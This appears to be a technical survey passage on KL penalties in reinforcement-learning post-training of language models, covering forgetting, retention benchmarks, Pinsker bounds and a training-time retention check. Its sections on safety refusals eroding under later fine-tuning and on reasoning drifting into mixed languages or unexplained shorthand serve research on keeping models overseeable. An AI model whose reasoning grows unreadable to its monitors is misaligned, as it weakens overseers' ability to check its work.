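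Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to a theorem that policy gradients converge to the nearest perfect policy. The theorem assumes that each round of training fits the filtered samples almost exactly and that the set of possible policies has a convenient geometry. They acknowledge that this second assumption generally doesn't hold for neural networks.

Real gradient steps also favor answers that are already common. In the earlier example based on Sinha and colleagues' equations, the odds of answer A over answer B rose from 1.5 to 12 by the time the policy was right 99 percent of the time. Its reverse KL from the starting policy was then 2.49 nats, slightly more than the 2.22 nats of the nearest policy with the same accuracy. Supervised training on examples that always give B would end farther away, at 3.13 nats.

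### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown (a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic). They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of mathematics problems and two safety test sets. The table gives their results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

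| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

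This is surprising at first, because one would expect reinforcement learning to forget more than supervised fine-tuning. With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning amounts to minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the reward-tilted optimum. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the policy can ignore part of the target distribution with little penalty as long as it fits another part well. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL from the example answers, which penalizes every omission.

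Chen and colleagues tested this intuition on simple curves. The target distribution had two humps, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the task to learn. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old hump to reach the new one, and the intuition held. By the time the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new hump, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL.

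The result changed when the policy had two bell curves, one already on the old hump. Training on the policy's own samples moved the second curve to the new hump and barely changed the first. Training on samples from the target moved probability from the old hump to the new one, reducing the overlap at the old hump by 0.12. A language model probably resembles the two-curve policy, since it already behaves differently in different contexts.

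This also fits the loss of diversity in trained models. Mode-seeking can lead a policy to settle on a single answer to each training prompt while its behavior on other prompts changes little.

Even training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new hump further from the policy's second curve. They also found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when it used correct answers that the model generated at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the training data), rather than at every step. Correct answers generated only once, before training, were not enough.

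### Exceptions to the KL rule

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting much less well. Its correlation with the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about a quarter of the variation. They estimated KL from only 100 examples, but some of the exceptions are too large to be explained by the resulting noise, so a KL threshold from one task can't be relied on for another. After GRPO on Countdown, Llama 1B had a KL of 70.6 nats and improved slightly on the other tasks, while Qwen 1.5B had a KL of only 3.0 nats and lost 14 points after supervised fine-tuning on its own initial answers to MMLU questions.

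Zhao and colleagues repeated the retention test after their GRPO runs on mathematics, all of which used a small KL penalty. They used the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*. The table shows the change in the six-benchmark average, in points, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Starting model | After AdamW | After Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, pretrained with AdamW | +0.04 ± 0.26 | +0.35 ± 0.20 |
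| 1.2B, pretrained with Muon | −0.34 ± 0.30 | −0.99 ± 0.79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.70 ± 0.24 | +0.14 ± 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.37 ± 0.09 | +0.35 ± 0.37 |

So training on mathematics caused little measurable damage, and both Qwen3 models improved slightly on average. But an average can hide a loss on a single benchmark. A gain of 0.70 could mean that one benchmark fell by 5 points and the other five rose by about 1.8 each.

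Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the models still predicted ordinary text. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, whose pretraining data they had, the loss on held-out pretraining documents rose by 0.008 to 0.040 nats per token. A rise of 0.040 means the model gives the correct next token about 4 percent less probability than before. Supervised fine-tuning of similar models in the study raised this loss by 0.36 to 0.84 nats per token.

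Whether KL predicted forgetting depended on how forgetting was measured. Across the learning-rate sweeps, higher forward KL came with higher loss on text for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, but not consistently for Qwen3. Qwen3's six-task average generally got worse as KL rose. For all four starting models, the optimizer with the lower KL at its chosen learning rate also had the better average, although most of the differences were within the noise. KL is therefore useful for ranking runs on the same model and data, but it can't replace the tests.

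### How much a KL value guarantees

KL does give one firm guarantee, if it comes from the right prompts. Suppose a test gives each response $y$ a score $f(y)$ between 0 and 1. The expected score can change most if every response that became more probable scores 1 and every response that became less probable scores 0, so

$$\Big|\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)f(y)\Big|\le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

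where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The second step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a version that is twice as loose, because their proof doesn't use the fact that scores can't be negative. The inequality also holds for averages over prompts.

| KL per response | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 1 point |
| 0.005 nats | 5 points |
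| 0.02 nats | 10 points |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points |
| 2 nats or more | No limit |

These limits are about as strict as they need to be. If a policy's success rate falls from 50 to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the KL is 0.0201 nats, almost exactly what the formula requires.

The guarantee is nearly useless for long responses. The KL would have to stay below 0.00002 nats per token to rule out a change of more than 10 points on 1,000-token answers. The guarantee is more useful for multiple-choice tests that the model answers with a single letter, where the program can compute the KL exactly from the letters' probabilities and values well below 0.02 nats are realistic.

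The guarantee applies only to the prompts on which the KL was measured, so a low KL in the training log doesn't limit how much an old skill can change. The earlier approximation for a small weight change, $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\,\delta$, shows why. The matrix $F$ depends on the prompts, so the same weight change can barely affect answers to mathematics problems but strongly affect answers about medicine. New-task KL can still predict forgetting in practice, because all tasks share the same weights and a large change in behavior on one often disturbs the others. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the link.

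*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a weakness of ordinary KL penalties. The paper tested vision-language models on a sequence of tasks chosen to be recent, unfamiliar to the models and hard enough to leave room for learning, and it found catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods. This fits the simulation in which distant targets caused forgetting, and it suggests that the reassuring results above are partly due to testing on tasks that were already somewhat familiar to the models.

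The paper's own method, CPO, instead penalizes an estimate of the KL on earlier tasks, $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where $F$ is a matrix for those tasks. It estimates each weight's importance from how far the weight has moved, which avoids computing extra gradients.

### Retention with and without a penalty

In most direct comparisons, an ordinary KL penalty has a small effect on forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models with KL coefficients of 0.05 and zero and found about the same balance between gains and losses, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Those models also forgot the most under GRPO, which matters because a comparison can't show whether a penalty prevents forgetting when there is little to prevent.

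*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for image tasks learned one after another. Removing the KL term from GRPO changed each of four measures by less than the reported margin of error.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports less favorable results for the KL penalty. It compares ordinary training, KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, and replay, which keeps training on successful responses from earlier in the run. The penalties reduced the loss of solved problems. On mathematics, however, both penalties held back learning and still allowed more loss than replay, so replay ended with better pass@1 and pass@64. On coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited improvement.

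These results suggest that a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model cannot protect skills learned during training, because the reference contains only the skills that existed before it. If the policy learns to solve a problem at step 200 and begins to lose the solution at step 400, the penalty may speed up the loss by pulling the policy back toward the starting model. Replay protects such skills because its examples come from the run itself.

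A stronger penalty can help a model keep older skills, but it can also restrict learning. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modifies the penalty so that a model can learn chat tasks without losing its mathematical ability. Even with this version, retention weakened when the coefficient was too small, and learning was restricted when it was too large. The paper uses a coefficient of 1.0, far above the usual values, though the modified formula makes the numbers hard to compare. Estimating the KL from batches of 16 instead of 8 substantially improved retention, while increasing the batch size to 32 added little. A penalty may therefore seem to fail because the KL estimate is noisy.

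### Safety behavior

Later training can easily erode refusals and other safety behavior because its reward usually doesn't measure them. When Khan and colleagues trained models with GRPO on mathematics, instructions and general knowledge, SafetyBench scores stayed within about 1.3 points of the starting model's, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 3.7 to 4.6 points. But SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model refuses a harmful request.

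Chen and colleagues included WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, which are more realistic safety sets, in their average over other tasks. That average barely changed after most GRPO runs. But for a model trained on Countdown, it covers five tests, so a 3-point loss on one safety set would lower it by only 0.6 points.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to train models of up to 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The score for safe behavior fell steadily as the KL from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models held up better. By about 0.3 nats per token, the models had lost nearly all of their general helpfulness as well. Most of this later training was supervised, so the results are weak evidence of how fast reinforcement learning erodes safety.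 Safety also declined in a further test that used GRPO with a reward for helpfulness in the later stage. The mathematics runs of Khan and colleagues may look safer because a reward for correct mathematics does not depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests, whereas a reward for helpfulness can conflict with refusing.

Their remedy changes the first stage. The safety training maximizes the worst reward that any policy within a given KL could have, which leads to the objective

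$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

A small $\lambda$ makes rare bad responses count heavily. Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.45. The second is more fragile because a small drift can make its bad responses common. Models trained this way kept more of their safety behavior after later fine-tuning. The method also worked for other skills, such as mathematics. A model trained on mathematics with this method and one trained with ordinary GRPO both started at 73.0 percent accuracy on MATH-500. After supervised fine-tuning on code, the first scored 64.5 percent and the second 42.3 percent.

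### Readable reasoning

The evidence on whether a KL penalty keeps written reasoning readable is limited and conflicting. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages despite a small penalty, while Deng and colleagues saw mixed-language responses become rarer in a model trained without one. Neither project compared the same run with and without a penalty.

A small KL coefficient would probably do little to prevent a policy from switching languages. Suppose the reference model gives a switch from English to Chinese a probability of one in a thousand at some point in the reasoning, and the policy always switches there. The log ratio is 6.9 nats. Once the text is in Chinese, the reference model also gives Chinese a high probability, so later tokens add almost nothing to the penalty. At a coefficient of 0.001, the switch reduces the reward by 0.007, which even a tiny gain in accuracy would outweigh. At 0.04,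 it reduces the reward by 0.28. A weak penalty is therefore better at preventing gibberish than at preventing a change of language or an unexplained shorthand that stays consistent.

The KL figure in the log is also a poor measure of readability. Reverse KL equals the average surprisal of the policy's text under the reference model, minus the policy's entropy. KL can therefore rise because the policy has become more certain, even if the surprisal hasn't changed. Plotting surprisal separately, as the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ per token, takes no extra computation and shows whether the reasoning is becoming less likely under the reference model. A more direct test of readability is to give a person or another model the reasoning without the final answer and ask which answer it supports.

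### A retention check during training

Before the first update, the developer chooses tests for every skill the finished model needs, including refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that resemble them, and holding ordinary conversations. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are a reasonable core because others have used them. The developer then runs the starting model on all the tests, using the same prompts, chat template and sampling settings as for later checkpoints, and saves its answer to each question.

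The starting model also writes several responses to a fixed set of prompts from outside the training subject. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with four responses each for their KL measurements, although theirs were mathematics prompts. Forward KL can then be estimated at every checkpoint from the saved text and its log-probabilities, with one forward pass and without generating new text. Forward KL can't detect bad behaviors that the starting model never showed, so the checkpoint still has to answer the test questions itself.

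The forward KL and the loss on a sample of general text take little compute, so they can be measured every 50 steps or so. The full set of tests can run every 100 or 200 steps, or immediately if either measure jumps.

Comparing answers question by question makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose that on a 500-question test, a checkpoint misses 30 questions that the starting model got right and correctly answers 15 that the starting model missed. Accuracy has fallen by 3 points. The standard error of the paired difference is $\sqrt{30+15}/500$, or 1.3 points, so the drop is probably real. With accuracy near 70 percent, comparing only the two overall scores would give a standard error of 2.9 points, and the same drop would look like noise. When a developer runs many tests, one or two can cross the threshold for a loss by chance, so the developer should rerun a failed test with fresh questions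 before changing the training.

A model's score can drop even when it still has the skill being tested. It may have picked up a habit from training, such as putting every answer in a box, that the test's scoring program can't parse. Reading 20 of the newly wrong answers usually shows whether this happened, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt can show whether the model still has the skill.

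If the loss is real, it is best to resume training from the last good checkpoint. The remedy with the longest record, going back to InstructGPT, is mixing in data for the damaged skill. If there is no reward or set of example answers for that skill, the developer can add its prompts to each batch and train on them with only the KL penalty, so that the penalty applies where the loss occurred. Any filter that drops groups with equal rewards must not exclude these prompts.
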